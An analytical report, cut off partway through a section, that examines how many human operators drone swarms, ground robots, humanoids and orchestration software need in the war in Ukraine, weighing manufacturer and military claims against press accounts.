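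Doubts about large groups of cooperating robots are still justified. RUSI wrote in July 2026 that swarms had not been used on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, despite small systems such as Pasika and the one made by Swarmer. KSE Institute (2026) found that in Ukraine a person was still usually involved in the decisions of military AI systems.

The most mature automation, which steers a drone in the final seconds of an attack, does the least to reduce the number of operators needed per robot. If software flies the last 15 seconds of a ten-minute FPV drone flight, more attacks may succeed, but the pilot's workload falls by only 2.5%. To direct several drones at once, the pilot needs software that handles the rest of the flight too.

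## How many operators do robots need in the war in Ukraine?

Most robots in the war in Ukraine still need at least one operator each. Some Ukrainian units repeatedly fly three drones with one operator, but the largest groups have appeared only in tests and company claims. Ground robots have spread much faster than drone swarms, and each still seems to occupy several people.

Ukraine is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that frontline units often have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 km of front. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, call the staffing of unmanned systems "chronically under-researched". Most available figures on how many people the robots need come from the armed forces or from manufacturers, and both have reasons to publish impressive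 ones.

### Three drones and three people

The best-known case of one operator controlling several drones in combat is the night attack by Swarmer's scout and two bombers. The Wall Street Journal described it in September 2025, and *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises the account. The operator marked an area to search and told the drones to attack once they had found the target. The scout plotted the route, and the bombers coordinated when to release their loads. The bombers were large quadcopters of a type that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

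A planner and a navigator worked alongside the operator. Swarmer says a conventional mission would need nine people instead of three. That is three people for each of the three drones, which matches the basic team of pilot, spotter and technician that a Ukrainian pilot described to Kyiv Post, although Swarmer's team of three did not include a technician.

The saving therefore depends on whether the nine include technicians. Suppose each of the three drones needs one technician, with or without the software. If the nine include the technicians, the software cuts the team from nine people to six, or by a third. If they don't, it cuts the team from 12 to six, or by half. Either saving would be valuable to a unit at half strength, but both are smaller than the two-thirds that Swarmer's figures imply.

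An officer told the Journal that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once, and tests had used as many as 25. In March 2026, The Straits Times still reported 25 as the largest number tested.

Larger groups strain the radio network. Cherevko says the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded it. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm as a group in which every member has all the information about every other member. Three drones form three pairs that have to exchange information, eight form 28, and 25 form 300. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones, so a test with 25 is far more demanding than eight missions with three.

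### A hundred thousand missions

In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko said that frontline users had conducted more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that the total since April 2024 had reached 100,000 missions by spring 2026. It also reports the company's claim that one swarm can include up to 690 drones, split into groups by task.

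These figures are hard to reconcile with the officer's account if every operation was a swarm attack. At 100 uses per unit, 70,000 operations would take 700 units as active as his. The company's revenue also seems small for so much combat use. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Swarmer to acquire some intellectual property of drone maker Vataga Drone* (2026) reports revenue of $330,000 in 2024 and $310,000 in 2025, together about $6 for each of the 100,000 missions.

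Low revenue doesn't disprove the claim, because Swarmer licenses its software to drone makers and may have given some of it away to gain users. A more likely explanation is that a "mission" can be any flight that uses the software, even one with a single drone. Kupriienko said in spring 2026 that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. By then, his company had spent six or seven months preparing the system for groups of ten or more FPV drones. In October, it agreed to buy designs from the drone maker Vataga, partly to use more FPV drones and interceptors in swarms in combat.

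### Drones that wait for a target

Sine Engineering's Pasika leaves more of the attack to the operator. Hambling (2025) explains in *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* that the operator selects places on a map and launches the drones together or one after another. The software keeps them apart on the way. While the drones circle and wait for a target, the operator can switch between their video feeds, choose a target and either fly a drone into it or let a separate guidance system steer the last stretch. The drones navigate by signals from small Sine radio modules nearby instead of satellite signals.

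Sine's founders say that Pasika is not an autonomous swarm. They claim that it makes operations three to five times as efficient, but don't explain how they measured this. The claim is plausible if it refers to the pilot's time. If an FPV flight lasts ten minutes and the pilot is needed only for the last two, the pilot could carry out five attacks in the time one conventional flight takes, as long as the other drones were already waiting. If the pilot is needed for a little over three minutes, the gain is threefold.

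To keep up with five attacks every ten minutes, the people at the launch site would then have to prepare and arm a drone every two minutes instead of every ten. They could prepare a group in advance, but the drones can circle only as long as their batteries last. Pasika therefore suits a short burst of attacks better than a steady stream.

The one published account from a named user fits this. An operator from Ukraine's 11th National Guard Brigade, call sign Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown one at a time. His account is more useful than a manufacturer's demonstration, but it doesn't include the number of drones or attacks.

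It is also unclear how many units use Pasika. Sine says hundreds of military units use its systems, but that includes its radio modules. Hambling reports that Pasika's users were still working with small numbers of drones in November 2025. They also used it for interceptors, minelaying and deliveries by the heavy Vampire drone. Deliveries suit one-to-many control because the destination is known beforehand. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion's cargo system works in much the same way. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the system's operator can switch between drones with one click.

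Other units are trying to do the same with bombers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has one operator control all five drones in a raid to save manpower.

### How many pilots flew Operation Spiderweb?

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones on 1 June 2025, apparently used one pilot for each drone, though writers often cite it as an example of a swarm. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a "corresponding number of drone operators" took part, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025).

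Zelensky did not give an exact number of operators, and a smaller group could have flown the drones in several waves. But an account by Vasyl Maliuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, supports the reading that each drone had its own operator. He told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that he had gathered the service's best operators in one control room and assigned each operator a particular aircraft to attack. Each operator also had a model of the terrain, with the houses and the route. This is close to ordinary FPV flying, except that the pilots were thousands of kilometres away.

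The drones were partly automated. Janes, the defence publisher, identified the control software from released footage as ArduPilot Mission Planner, which can fly a drone to chosen points automatically and exchange data with it over mobile phone networks. Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control near the targets. Automating the flight to the targets did not reduce the number of pilots, probably because many drones had to attack within a short time. With fewer pilots, some drones would have had to wait while the Russians recovered from the surprise.

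Spiderweb instead needed fewer people at the launch site. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that drivers who knew nothing of the plan brought the drones close to the bases in wooden sheds on flatbed lorries. According to Maliuk, the sheds had solar panels and batteries to keep the drones charged. In a statement quoted by The Aviationist (2025), Zelensky said the people who had helped inside Russia left before the attack. So the launch needed no explosives engineer or technician on site, but the preparation took 18 months and an unknown number of people.

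The 117 drones were piloted separately, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, concludes that they did not act as a collective intelligence. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like", which is fair in the sense that many drones attacked at about the same time, but the term would be misleading if applied to the operator ratio, which was about one operator per drone.

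### Has anyone used swarms on a meaningful scale?

RUSI judged in July 2026 that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, which doesn't rule out live-fire trials. Militarnyi concluded much the same in August about both Ukraine and Russia. It argued that Russia uses drones in large numbers but with little coordination, since hundreds of its long-range Shahed drones generally follow routes planned in advance, while Ukraine has coordinated drones only in small numbers.

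DroneXL (2025), by contrast, had cited analysts in September 2025 who saw Swarmer's attacks as the first documented routine use of swarms in combat. Both judgements can be true, because a few units can use swarms routinely while swarms remain a tiny part of the war. The officer's 100 missions with three drones each come to about 300 drone flights, while Hambling expected Ukraine to use two million FPV drones in 2025.

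Kupriienko's own statement that cooperation is not yet widespread is good evidence that Swarmer's 100,000 missions were not all attacks by three cooperating drones. If they had been, they would amount to 300,000 flights in two years, and RUSI's judgement would be wrong. Another possible exception is a series of Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026, in which Russian commentators counted 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. The Economist thinks swarms may have played a role. Without knowing how many pilots took part or whether the drones communicated, we can't tell these strikes apart from several hundred ordinary flights.

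RUSI's judgement is about swarms, but one-to-many control is more common than swarming. For example, an operator can send five cargo drones along separate routes without the drones having to react to one another. The table covers both kinds of operation and lists who supplied the evidence.

| Operation | Drones per operator | Source of the figure | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV attack | 1 | Pilots and independent analysts | Routine |
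| Cargo drones of the Da Vinci Wolves | Several | Defence ministry | Regular in one battalion |
| Swarmer, usual group | 3 | Ukrainian officer, through the press | Repeated in some units |
| Swarmer, largest group in combat | 8 | Press report | Occasional |
| Swarmer, largest test | 25 | Manufacturer | Test only |
| Swarmer, stated maximum | 690 | Manufacturer | Claim only |
| Pasika | Small groups | Manufacturer and one user | Combat use, extent unknown |
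| Lasar's Group bombers | 5 | Press report | One unit |
| Operation Spiderweb | About 1 | President and security service | One operation |

### Thirty thousand ground missions a month

Ground robots have become routine in the war, unlike swarms. Ukraine's defence ministry reported 9,072 ground-robot missions in March 2026 and a record 31,398 in October, according to the monthly series reproduced in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026).

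| Month | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fewer than 3,000 | Fewer than 97 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 242 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 293 |
| June 2026 | 16,663 | 555 |
| September 2026 | 28,491 | 950 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The number of missions grew more than tenfold in a year, although growth slowed from 26% in August to 10% in October. All these figures come from the army. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), units log each successful mission in Ukraine's Delta software and earn points to buy equipment. This gives them a reason to report every trip, and perhaps to split one large delivery into two. The ministry says it verifies each mission through Delta. Because units log successes, the total probably leaves out many trips on which the robot never arrived, even though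 people had to prepare and steer it.

Most of these missions are deliveries. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take over labour rather than make the army more lethal.

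Zelensky said in April that 22,000 robot missions in three months had saved lives 22,000 times. That would be true only if a soldier would have died on every one of those missions. The missions kept people off dangerous routes, but nobody has published an estimate of how many casualties this prevented.

### Positions taken without infantry

Combat missions are a small share of all robot missions but get most of the attention. Bidochko dates Ukraine's first fully robotic operation, by the Khartia brigade, to late 2024. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of what appears to be the same attack, but places it a year later. The attack involved 50 drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. Russian FPV drones attacked the robots, and one robot fired back with its machine gun. Khartia then sent in soldiers to secure the position,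 and they found dead Russians there.

If each drone had its own pilot, flying 50 drones at once would have taken 50 pilots, plus drivers for the ground robots and people to arm the machines. Some of the drones probably flew in turn, so there may have been fewer pilots. Even so, this assault without infantry may well have taken more people than an infantry assault on the same position, though very few of them had to approach it.

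In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade captured Russian soldiers using only robots and drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* (2025). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the robot unit, told CNN that this was the first time anyone had stormed a position and taken prisoners this way, and that nobody had fired a shot. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko call the claim hard to corroborate. They mention a pilot miles behind the front but don't give the total number of people who operated the robots and drones.

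Zinkevych wants to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. The main obstacle is holding ground. Tollast told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to do this, much like tanks without infantry. But the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, says that a robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days. The robot needed only light maintenance and a recharged battery every two days, but somebody still had to reach it or bring it back about 22 times.

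### The people and drones behind one ground robot

Ukraine's armed forces do not seem to publish a standard crew size for ground robots, so any figure is an estimate. A robot needs a driver because software still can't navigate rough ground reliably. Swarmer adapted its system to ground robots about two years before Kryzhanivska's report, but navigation remained a major problem.

The driver of a ground robot often needs a second view, because the robot's camera is close to the ground, where grass, craters and rubble block it. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, told Defense One that both armies often use a drone overhead to guide the robot to its target. A reconnaissance drone in Ukraine usually has a team of two or three. With the driver, that makes three or four people and two robots for one delivery, not counting the people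 who load, charge and repair the machines. If one drone team guides a column of three ground robots, the number falls to about two people per ground robot.

Long missions keep these people busy for hours. Bidochko describes an evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026, in which a Bizon robot travelled about 12 km each way to fetch a wounded soldier from an area too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. The trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot, which briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. If one driver and a two-person drone team were on duty throughout, the rescue took 36 person-hours.

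The army is short of infantry, and the people who drive robots are not available to hold trenches, although they no longer have to carry supplies through the most dangerous area. Robots help the army most where one delivery replaces several soldiers who would each carry part of the load on foot.

### When a robot lasts three or four missions

Ground robots near Kupiansk used to complete 12 to 15 missions each but now last only three or four, according to a Khartia commander in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). He blames FPV drones and mines. These figures come from one commander in one hard-fought sector, and robots elsewhere may last longer.

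Such losses mean more work per delivery for the people behind the front, who have to collect each new robot, fit its radio and other equipment, test it and bring it forward. The table uses an illustrative figure of ten working hours per robot for this.

| | 12 to 15 missions per robot | 3 or 4 missions per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robots needed for 100 missions | 7 to 8 | 25 to 33 |
| Working hours to prepare them | 67 to 83 | 250 to 333 |
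| Preparation per mission | About 45 minutes | About 3 hours |

The driver's work per mission and the operator ratio have not changed in this example, but preparation hours have roughly quadrupled. There may be less repair work, because a destroyed robot never reaches the workshop. But when a robot is lost on its way to the front, its cargo is lost too, so the crew has to load another robot and make the trip again.

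Bidochko reports an extreme case in which a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him. The seventh completed a 64 km journey and brought him back alive. The rescue was a very inefficient use of labour and equipment, but if soldiers had made the six failed attempts, many might have died.

Losing robots can also push people back into danger. In November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year, and said this was forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The ministry may be counting every hit, including those on robots Russia later repaired, while the General Staff may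 be counting only destroyed robots. Neither figure measures how many supply runs Russian soldiers have taken over, but their positions still need food and ammunition, which soldiers have to carry when the robots run out.

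## In what ways can one robot operate another?

A robot can carry another robot, give it tasks, service it or, if the first robot has hands, work controls built for a person. Writers often describe all of these as one robot operating another. In most real cases, the first robot only delivers the second or relays its signals, and a person still steers the second.

| Role | What the first robot does | Who controls the second robot | Status in late 2026 |
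|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier robot | Transports or launches another robot, or relays its signals | Usually its own operator | Used in combat |
| Lead robot | Gives other robots their tasks or routes | Software, within limits that a person sets | Partial examples in combat |
| Servicing robot | Reloads, recharges or repairs another robot | The same person or software as before | Announced |
| Humanoid robot | Uses controls or weapons built for people | The humanoid, which may have an operator of its own | Demonstrations and disputed tests |

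One machine can fill several roles. For example, the humanoids that Mykhailo Fedorov wants for his Army of Robots would act as servicing robots whenever they changed another robot's battery.

### A ground robot delivered by helicopter

In 2009, Wired reported on a planned test in which an unmanned helicopter would deliver a ground robot, which would then place sensors. Each robot was to have its own operator, so the plan needed as many operators as if the robots had worked separately.

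That year the American defence company Northrop Grumman showed a similar idea at a meeting of army aviators. Shephard Media's *Quad-A 2009* (2009) describes a pod on the side of the company's Fire Scout unmanned helicopter, with a ramp for a small ground robot to drive down. The design was still only "a concept".

By February 2010, the company had flown a demonstration during an army experiment at Fort Benning, Georgia. Solar Daily's *Fire Scout Deploys Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2010) and HeliHub (2010) both carry the company's account. The helicopter flew to a chosen area, checked that it was clear and landed by itself at a preplanned point. When sensors on its skids detected the ground, a command released the ground robot. Seconds later the helicopter climbed again, watched from above and relayed commands between the ground robot and its controller. It is unclear whether this was the test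 Wired had described.

Software had taken over the landing, but a person still controlled the ground robot. Because the helicopter served as the relay, an enemy who shot it down would also have cut off the ground robot. Relaying also took up the helicopter's time. If a delivery flight takes 20 minutes there and back and a ground robot works for two hours, a helicopter that leaves after each delivery can bring six robots in the time that one acting as a relay supports a single robot.

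### Carrier robots in Ukraine

The relay drones that Ukrainian FPV teams use are also carrier robots, because they pass on signals for another drone, but each relay drone needs its own pilot.

Ukraine has also launched drones from unmanned boats and ground robots. A small drone has little battery power, so it helps a lot to launch it close to its target while its pilot stays far away. But the carrier doesn't reduce the number of pilots. If a boat launches four FPV drones at once, the attack takes four pilots and someone to steer the boat. One pilot could fly the four drones in turn, but at ten minutes per flight the boat would have to wait near the enemy coast for 40 minutes. Lorries carried the drones to Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, but people drove them, so they were not carrier robots.

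Drones have also carried ground robots into battle. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said in September 2026 that heavy drones had taken ground robots to the Russian rear during the Vivaldi operation near Lyman, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* (2026) reports that Ukraine also landed armed robots from the water, and attributes part of the country's success in retaking territory that year to robots dropped behind enemy lines.

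It is hard to tell how large a part this played in the operation. The corps' commander, Andriy Biletsky, said the whole operation had retaken 277 square kilometres, but that figure includes the results of infantry, artillery and every other weapon. The number of robots the drones carried is not public.

People still controlled the ground robots, at least in the part of the operation the corps gave details about. In that part, operators fired pairs of grenade launchers from the robots at Russian positions, then drove the robots into the fortifications and blew them up.

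Software may soon do more of the driving. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that a robot from the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard drove nearly 20 km along a set route without intervention from its operator. The regiment's soldiers call this a world first. They had made a three-dimensional model of the route beforehand with a laser sensor, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to navigate and detect obstacles. The robot still occupied an operator, who could concentrate on mines and ambushes by FPV drones.

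This method suits a supply route that the same unit uses repeatedly, but a ground robot that a drone sets down behind Russian lines has to cross terrain that its own side has never scanned from the ground. A drone could perhaps scan the route from the air first. Until that works reliably, a robot delivered this way will probably need a driver.

### Lead robots and the price of having a leader

A lead robot decides what other robots do next. It would reduce the number of operators needed per robot more than a carrier does, because a person could give the leader one order and let it pass the details to the other robots.

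Engineers have long worked on the communication that one robot needs to operate another. In 2010, the Georgia Tech Research Institute demonstrated two small drones and a robotic Porsche Cayenne. Scientific American (2010) describes the demonstration as a step towards machines that would work together to locate a suspect or test the air for toxic chemicals. The drones and the car were meant to exchange information as partners, with none of them in charge of the others.

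The closest thing to a lead robot in combat is the scout in Swarmer's groups of three drones. The scout plots the route, but the two bombers decide when to attack. In Rostec's test with up to ten drones, the drones reportedly divided the tasks among themselves, without a permanent leader.

A leader would reduce radio traffic. If each drone reports only to the leader, a group of 25 needs 24 connections instead of 300. That is a considerable advantage for a system such as Swarmer's, whose drones once overloaded their own network.

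The disadvantage is that the enemy can disable the group by destroying the leader. Suppose five drones attack together, each with a 20% chance of being shot down on the way. If any drone can take over the others' tasks, four arrive on average, and the chance of losing all five is about one in 3,000. If the group cannot act without its leader, the attack fails completely one time in five, and the average number of drones that can still attack falls to about 3.4.

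The drones could select a successor in advance, but they would still need to detect when the leader is gone. Russia's V2U drones have the same problem with their queue. Jamming could cause two drones to take command at once, and they might give the others conflicting tasks. The bidding methods described earlier avoid this by having no leader, but they require more messages.

Mistakes also spread faster. If three drones each inspect a vehicle separately, one may recognise it as a tractor. But when two bombers rely entirely on a scout's identification, one mistake by the scout sends both to the tractor.

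The software that assigns tasks can also run at a command post instead of traveling with the group. There it acts as an orchestrator, turning a person's order into instructions for different kinds of robots. To stop it, the enemy has to find the command post or cut its links, rather than shoot down one drone.

### Robots that change batteries

Robots that service other robots could save more labour than the other kinds, because the people who arm, charge and repair robots often outnumber those who steer them. But they are the least developed kind, and in Ukraine people still do nearly all of this work. The sheds in Operation Spiderweb kept the drones charged without anyone present, but they used cables that were already plugged in, which is much easier than replacing a battery in a muddy field.

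The robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, with about 22 battery changes. Five such robots guarding neighbouring positions would need about 110 battery changes in that time. If one servicing robot looked after all five and itself needed a person every ten days, people would make four visits instead of 110.

A servicing robot saves visits only if it is reliable or has many robots to look after. One that breaks down every two days and looks after only one gun needs as many visits as it saves. A person or a supply robot also has to bring charged batteries and ammunition. A servicing robot that drives between the hidden guns several times a week could lead enemy drones to all five.

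Simpler measures could achieve part of the same result. A battery with twice the capacity would halve the number of visits without a second robot. If designers gave all ground robots the same easy-to-reach battery slot, a wheeled robot with a basic arm might be able to swap the batteries. But existing equipment has catches, lids and ammunition belts made for fingers, so some developers want to build humanoid servicing robots.

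### The case for a robot with hands

A humanoid could in principle use any rifle, vehicle or tool that an army already owns, and it could get past obstacles that stop wheels and tracks, such as the steps, ladders and narrow entrances in trenches and cellars.

Hands are rarely useful for controlling another robot, because most military robots already take commands by radio, satellite or cable, and a second robot can send those commands over a data connection. Hands are rarely useful for firing weapons either. Ukrainian ground robots already fire machine guns and grenade launchers by remote control, and a motorised mount holds a gun more steadily than a walking machine can. A humanoid is worthwhile only where one place has many different manual jobs, such as clearing a jammed gun, opening a hatch and plugging in a cable, and where adapting the equipment for each job would cost too much.

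A humanoid also has to keep its balance on mud and rubble, which uses power even when it stands still. If it loses power in the middle of a step, it may fall, and somebody then has to pick it up or leave it there. A wheeled robot that loses power usually stays upright and at worst blocks the path. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost and technical limits to favour simpler wheeled machines for now.

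### Did the Phantom MK-1 reach Ukraine?

Foundation Future Industries, a company in San Francisco, says it has tested humanoid robots in Ukraine. Its Phantom MK-1 is based on Alex, a robot from Boardwalk Robotics, a smaller company that Foundation bought in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*.

Foundation says two MK-1s left for Ukraine in February 2026. Semafor reported in April that tests had begun with robots that could inspect and transport weapons. In May, The Next Web described the tests as logistics work in hazardous areas, backed by the American government and involving Ukrainian officials. Foundation called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre.

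Craig Smith, an independent journalist who followed the delivery, says instead that the robots got stuck at the Polish border. TecnoAndroid, which relays his account, adds that Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc did not rebut it when asked, and mentioned only a pilot demonstration at an unspecified location. LeBlanc also withdrew a claim that Foundation had presented the robot to Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation.

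The company's version was still circulating in November. RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), which cites Foundation, reports that Ukraine received both robots for trials in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The trials reportedly showed that a robot in the field has to get up by itself after a fall, and that it needs stronger joints and a longer battery life. The MK-1 also had too little protection against moisture and dust and couldn't carry heavy loads. These findings are believable, and they confirm the usual objections to humanoids even though Foundation has every reason to play them down. But trials in a wet field in Florida could have produced the same findings, so they don't establish whether the robots reached Ukraine.

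It is also unclear how much of the time a person steered the robots. Foundation says it supports military use as long as a person makes the final decision on using force. A remotely steered humanoid would meet that condition, and so would one that walked and worked by itself and needed a person's approval only before shooting.

In a promotional video from May 2026, a person hands the MK-1 a mortar round. The robot slowly lowers the round over the mouth of the barrel, then lets it drop. The person could presumably have loaded the round faster and had to stand next to the mortar anyway, so the robot reduced neither labour nor risk.

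Foundation has since presented a successor, the MK-2, and claims that it solves some of these problems:

- It can carry up to 91 kg, roughly the weight of a grown man without equipment.
- It has protection against rain and dust.
- Its materials and parts cost half as much as before.
- Its software can learn some operations from as few as 60 demonstrations by a person.

If reloading a machine gun, changing a battery and placing a sensor each count as one operation, 180 demonstrations might cover all three under tidy conditions. Handling a twisted ammunition belt or a battery lid frozen shut would probably take many more. A fallen humanoid is heavy, even with stronger joints. uInterview's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Soldier Startup Misses Payroll* gives the existing Phantom's weight as 80 kg, so one soldier would struggle to drag it out of a trench.

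In July 2026, Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* quoted a chief executive's forecast that humanoids could go to war as early as that year. Foundation plans to begin early production of the MK-2 at the start of 2027, but it may not have the money. IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance*, citing CNBC, reports that employees were last paid on 15 October and learned on 20 November that their health insurance had ended.

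Foundation's military contracts are also weaker evidence of demand than they appear. The company has cited $24 million in Pentagon work, but several of the contracts came with the purchase of Boardwalk, and others belonged to a research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The contracts therefore show that the Pentagon paid for research on walking robots, not that it ordered humanoid soldiers.

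### The Army of Robots and its deadlines

Fedorov plans to start humanoids on smaller jobs. He presented the Army of Robots, a private venture, at a technology conference in Lviv on 26 September 2026, about two months after President Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister. Tech.eu reports that his team wants to invest in defence companies, start its own projects, test the results with the military and rapidly expand production of whatever works. Fedorov is also setting up an investment fund, whose first lead investor is Alex Karp, head of the American software company Palantir.

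According to Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026), Fedorov expects humanoids to reload a machine gun, change a battery or install a sensor, because a robot can learn such tasks quickly. These are sensible choices because each task is short and the equipment stays in one place, so the humanoid wouldn't have to walk far under fire.

His longer list is far more ambitious and includes evacuating the wounded, clearing mines, defending positions and attacking targets. To evacuate a soldier, a humanoid would have to lift an injured person without worsening the injuries, then carry that person over rough ground. UA.News reports that even the wheeled and tracked robots now in service account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

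Fedorov has set deadlines for three achievements:

| Goal | Deadline, counted from the launch |
|---|---|
| A humanoid robot kills an enemy soldier | Late March 2027 |
| Robots successfully assault a position without infantry | Late September 2027 |
| Robots and drones carry out a joint operation, communicating through algorithms | Late September 2027 |

A kill by a humanoid would attract attention but prove little about whether humanoids are useful, because an operator could steer the humanoid and fire its weapon from a distance, as is already possible with wheeled robots. A better measure would be the number of reloads or battery changes a humanoid completed without a soldier coming near, which relates directly to the tasks Fedorov described.

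An assault without infantry may already have happened, if the 3rd Assault Brigade's account of July 2025 is right. Fedorov's goal would be new only if the robots also held the ground.

The joint operation comes closest to having robots direct other robots, but the wording is vague. A drone that sends a trench's coordinates to a ground robot communicates through an algorithm, even if people steer both machines. In a more demanding case, a drone would detect that a ground robot had stopped, send another in its place and reroute a third. To tell these cases apart, an observer would need to know how many orders people gave after the operation started.

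Fedorov's launch material describes people's role in different ways. In his video, which used AI-generated images of robots fighting in trenches, the narrator said that people control the systems from a safe distance, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Mediafax reports that the humanoids would work autonomously alongside drones and ground vehicles. Both could be true if people set the goals and the machines do the rest, but such a system is much harder to build than a remotely steered humanoid.

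An attack near Lyman, if it took place, would show what happens when many ground robots advance without such a system. Russian channels claim that Ukraine sent 28 at once in late October 2026 and that Russian drones stopped the attack. They say 18 of the robots carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. Defence24 reports that Ukraine's command had not confirmed any of this by 6 November. If every robot had its own driver, the attack would have taken 28 drivers, plus the teams flying reconnaissance drones to show them the terrain. Software that let the robots coordinate could reduce the number of drivers, but it wouldn't stop FPV drones from destroying the robots.

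Cost could decide whether humanoids play a part in such attacks. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* that Fedorov wants to pay $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and sees a need for tens of thousands. At that price, 20,000 humanoids would cost $200 million to $400 million. If they lasted only three or four missions each, like the ground robots near Kupiansk, each mission would cost about $2,500 to $6,700 in lost robots. An army might willingly pay that to keep a soldier out of danger, but a wheeled robot that did the same job for less would be the better purchase. The price is only a target, and no manufacturer has publicly committed to it.

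At the launch, Fedorov was still looking for engineers, partner companies and someone to lead the technical work, and no public demonstration seems to have followed by late November. Six months is very little time to develop a humanoid from scratch. The quickest way to meet the March deadline would be to buy an existing humanoid, arm it and have a person steer it. It would then need a human operator like any other robot, and soldiers in the trench would still have to change the batteries.

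## Can software turn a commander's orders into instructions for a mixed fleet?

An orchestrator is software that turns a person's order into instructions for different robots. With one, an army might not have to train operators on every manufacturer's controls. Companies have shown orchestrators directing a handful of machines, but nobody appears to have published how often the software produces the wrong instructions from a military order.

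### One order and three robots

The Pentagon wants software that can carry out an order to scan a coastline, avoid a certain zone and report back within minutes, according to AI Spectrum India. Suppose a commander gives such an order for a 24 km coast, with a report due in ten minutes. The fleet has two drones that each search 1 km per minute and an unmanned boat that searches 0.5 km per minute. Each robot starts at the edge of its own stretch of coast.

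The software first turns the speech into text, then sorts the text into fixed fields for the task, the area, the forbidden zone and the deadline. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can do the sorting. But the words alone don't specify which coast and zone the commander means, so the commander also has to mark them on a map.

Next, the software divides the search. In ten minutes, the two drones can cover 10 km each and the boat 5 km, for a total of 25 km, which is just enough. The robots could divide the stretches among themselves by bidding, as described earlier. With a larger fleet, a person or a program also has to choose which robots to send. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes software that helps make this choice by simulating different combinations of drones and sensors.

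A separate program then compares each planned route with the limits. Suppose one drone's route crosses the forbidden zone, and flying around it adds 3 km. The robots now have to travel 27 km at a combined speed of 2.5 km per minute, which takes 10.8 minutes, so no plan can satisfy the whole order. The software could send the drone through a corner of the zone, leave 2 km of coast unsearched or report 48 seconds late.

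The right choice depends on the commander's reasons. The zone may contain friendly air defences that would fire on the drone, or the deadline may be the last moment a landing force can turn back. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when it launched its orchestrator project, wants troops to give orders that express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The coast order includes the first three but no priorities, so the software should ask the commander for them.

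If the commander accepts the delay, the software writes separate instructions for each robot. AI Spectrum India reports that the Pentagon wants this step to use a universal command format and "platform playbooks", which presumably list what each type of vehicle can do. For a drone, "search" might become a list of map points and a height. The boat would need map points, a speed and a minimum water depth.

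Finally, the software combines the robots' reports. If both drones see a fishing boat where their stretches meet, the software has to work out whether there is one boat or two. It also has to show which parts of the coast remain unsearched.

### Mistakes that a person can catch

Each step can introduce a different mistake, and a person needs different information to notice it.

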